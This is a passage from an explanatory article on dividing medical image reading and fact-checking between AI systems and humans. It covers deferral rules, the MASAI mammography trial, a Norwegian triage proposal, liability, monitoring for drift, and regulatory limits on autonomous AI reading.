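People did worse than the AI whenever it rated a statement's probability of being true below 33% or above 69%. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. But their errors came mainly from overconfidence in their own judgement. They gave the AI's information nearly the right weight, unlike the radiologists, who seemed to give it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice more.

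### Rules that pass on uncertain cases

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) used German screening data to simulate an AI that decided only the mammograms it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. On data from outside its training sites, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. Yet dividing the cases raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 compared with the radiologist alone, and the AI decided 63% of the cases. An AI can therefore be useful for deciding some cases even if it is less accurate than radiologists overall.

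The AI's confidence alone doesn't show whether it or the radiologist is more likely to be right, because the radiologist may also find the AI's uncertain cases difficult. CoDoC, a system Google researchers published in 2023, uses past cases to compare how often the AI and clinicians were right at each level of the AI's score. It then accepts the AI's answer or defers to a clinician accordingly. On British mammograms, it would have cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

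*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) explains why such a rule needs data on the people and cases it will serve. Suppose two decision-makers each give accurate probabilities, and a fixed rule turns these into a yes or no. The theorem implies that any fixed rule, including following whoever is more confident, will do worse than the less accurate decision-maker on some set of cases, unless it essentially always follows the same one. One safer arrangement is for one of them to handle only the obvious cases.

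### When readers know why they received a case

The German and British results are both based on the assumption that radiologists would read the cases passed to them as they had before. But radiologists who know that the AI has removed the clearly healthy patients should expect more disease among the rest. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI clears 6,000 women, including one with cancer. The rate of cancer among the other 4,000 is then 1.2% instead of 0.5%.

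Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky allow for this with a single curve, V(x), which gives people's accuracy when they are told the chance of a "yes" is x. They call it a sufficient statistic because, if people respond only to that probability, the curve contains everything a designer needs to know about them. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, and the designer automates the cases where this exceeds V(x). If people receive the remaining cases without individual predictions, their accuracy should be V at the average probability for those cases.

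In one example, the AI accepts every statement it considers more than 58% likely to be true and passes the rest to people without showing its probabilities. Earlier methods would predict that people judge 61.2% of those correctly, based on how they judged the same statements when mixed with all the others. The curve predicts 65.3%, because people would know that fewer of the remaining statements are true. The experiment didn't test this policy, but it tested five others on 2,000 new participants.

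| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three AI levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with AI | 75.1% | 74.9% |

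The AI alone scored 73.3%, slightly better than people who saw its probability for every statement. Leaving the high-confidence cases to the AI raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. This supports the radiology finding that shared reading adds little once the AI handles the high-confidence cases alone. However, showing uncertain predictions harmed the radiologists' performance but not the fact-checkers'.

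The curve may work less well for radiologists. It assumes that only the stated probability matters, which is less plausible when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Among statements that were equally true or false, the fact-checkers' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20). A radiologist and an AI study the same X-ray, so their judgements may be more strongly correlated. People can also misunderstand why they received a case. Some clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues may have done so when the software deferred to them.

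Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also used the curve to predict the effect of a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search got 86.4% of the statements right by itself. With this model, the best policy would pass 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the gain over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. A better AI could have a similar effect in radiology, where the delegation analysis used a model from 2019.

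### A rule that also uses the image

A radiologist can add more on one X-ray than on another with the same AI prediction. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the image as well as the prediction to decide how to handle each case. "Impressionable" means that people's answers depend on how they see the AI's output. The method trains a model to predict the result of each option, such as asking a radiologist with or without showing the AI's prediction. A hospital can then enter its own cost for a radiologist's time, and the method picks the best option for each case without retraining.

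One of its tests reuses readings by the 159 radiologists in design 1 of the chest X-ray experiment. Gao and colleagues trained the model on 259 patients and tested it on 65. The score is one minus the original experiment's measure of error, so higher is better. A cost of 0.02 means that a radiologist's reading must improve the score by at least 0.02 to be worthwhile.

| Cost of a reading | Airspace opacity: cases with a radiologist | Airspace opacity: score | Cardiomediastinal abnormality: cases with a radiologist | Cardiomediastinal abnormality: score |
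|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 0.795 | 78.5% | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | 53.8% | 0.774 | 1.5% | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 0.720 | 0% | 0.768 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0.697 | 0% | 0.768 |

The last row shows the AI alone. For airspace opacity, adding radiologists' help, with their time counted as free, raised the score by almost 0.10. Part of that gain may come from the AI's probabilities being too high, which a hospital could correct without a radiologist. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, involving a radiologist in 78.5% of cases gave the same score as the AI alone.

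Gao and colleagues report gains of 0.024 and 0.025 on the two findings when readings are free. They compare their method with the single option that did best on the training patients, which was to have radiologists read every case with AI. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the gain shows only that this option did badly on the test patients, since leaving every case to the AI would have done as well as their method. With 65 test patients, gains this small could also be due to chance. The results don't separate radiologists who saw the AI's prediction from those who didn't, so they can't confirm that radiologists should mostly work without it.

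### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

European screening programmes often have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to a workflow in which AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious examinations.

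The results were published in two *Lancet* journals. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) adds interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one.

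| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI-supported group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. Of those 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test of whether screening finds the cancers that matter. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI.

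MASAI tested a whole workflow, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the AI's marks, its scores, or the second reading for high-risk women. It had no group in which the AI read alone, so we also can't tell whether the radiologists improved on the AI or lost some of its accuracy. It didn't test separate roles either, because radiologists read every mammogram and could see the AI's output. It does show that shared reading can work well in practice when radiologists spend more time on the riskiest cases.

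A proposal from Norway would go further and have only the AI read low-risk scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 past examinations with digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Sending radiologists only the scans that the AI rated high-risk could have reduced human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one missed cancer for every 6,000 women screened. The AI might offset some of these missed cancers by flagging others that radiologists overlook, but a study of past scans can't show whether radiologists would act on those flags.

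### For and against separate roles

Dividing cases between radiologist and AI saves time and prevents some of the mistakes described earlier, because a radiologist can't misjudge a prediction they never see. It may also make radiologists more alert, because sorting makes cancer more common in the cases they read. Breast radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed far more cancers when cancer was rare than when half the cases had it. In the invented screening example, however, the rate rises only from 0.5% to 1.2%, so any gain in alertness might be small.

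Liability is harder to settle. If an AI working alone clears a patient who has cancer, no radiologist has signed the report, and the hospital or the manufacturer would have to answer for the error. Raising m doesn't account for this. In the airspace opacity analysis, the AI still reads 49% of cases alone however heavily a miss is weighted, because it makes fewer or less serious errors on them. A hospital might still refuse to let it do so if the hospital would bear more of the blame for the AI's errors than for a radiologist's.

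Rare findings are a stronger objection to dividing cases. An AI can assign a low probability to every disease it was trained to detect on an X-ray and still miss something else, which a radiologist might notice while looking for pneumonia. Data from 324 patients can't show how often this would happen.

The AI's accuracy may also change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. When a radiologist reads every case, a run of odd predictions may attract attention, but nobody sees the errors in cases the AI decides alone. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of those cases, though the sample would have to be large. Suppose the AI normally misses disease in five of every 1,000 patients it clears, and the rate doubles. In a sample of 500, expected misses rise from 2.5 to 5, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 4,000, they rise from 20 to 40,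 which is unlikely to be chance.

Loss of skill could be a reason for or against dividing cases. Radiologists who never see the easy cases handled by the AI get less practice at recognising the normal range of healthy images. But they read the remaining cases without help, so they may keep more of their unaided skill than colleagues who see AI output on every scan.

### What AI may read alone

Regulators have mostly approved AI to support radiologists. An August 2026 paper by Agarwal and colleagues still describes this as the FDA's practice, although the review it cites dates from 2020. The FDA has allowed autonomous reading outside radiology. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor interpreting them. For mammograms, rules under the US Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require a qualified doctor to interpret the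 images, which would prohibit the Norwegian proposal.

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark, which permits sale in the European Union, for ChestLink, a program that reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. This is close to the division supported by the delegation analysis, except that the AI handles only X-rays it classifies as normal.
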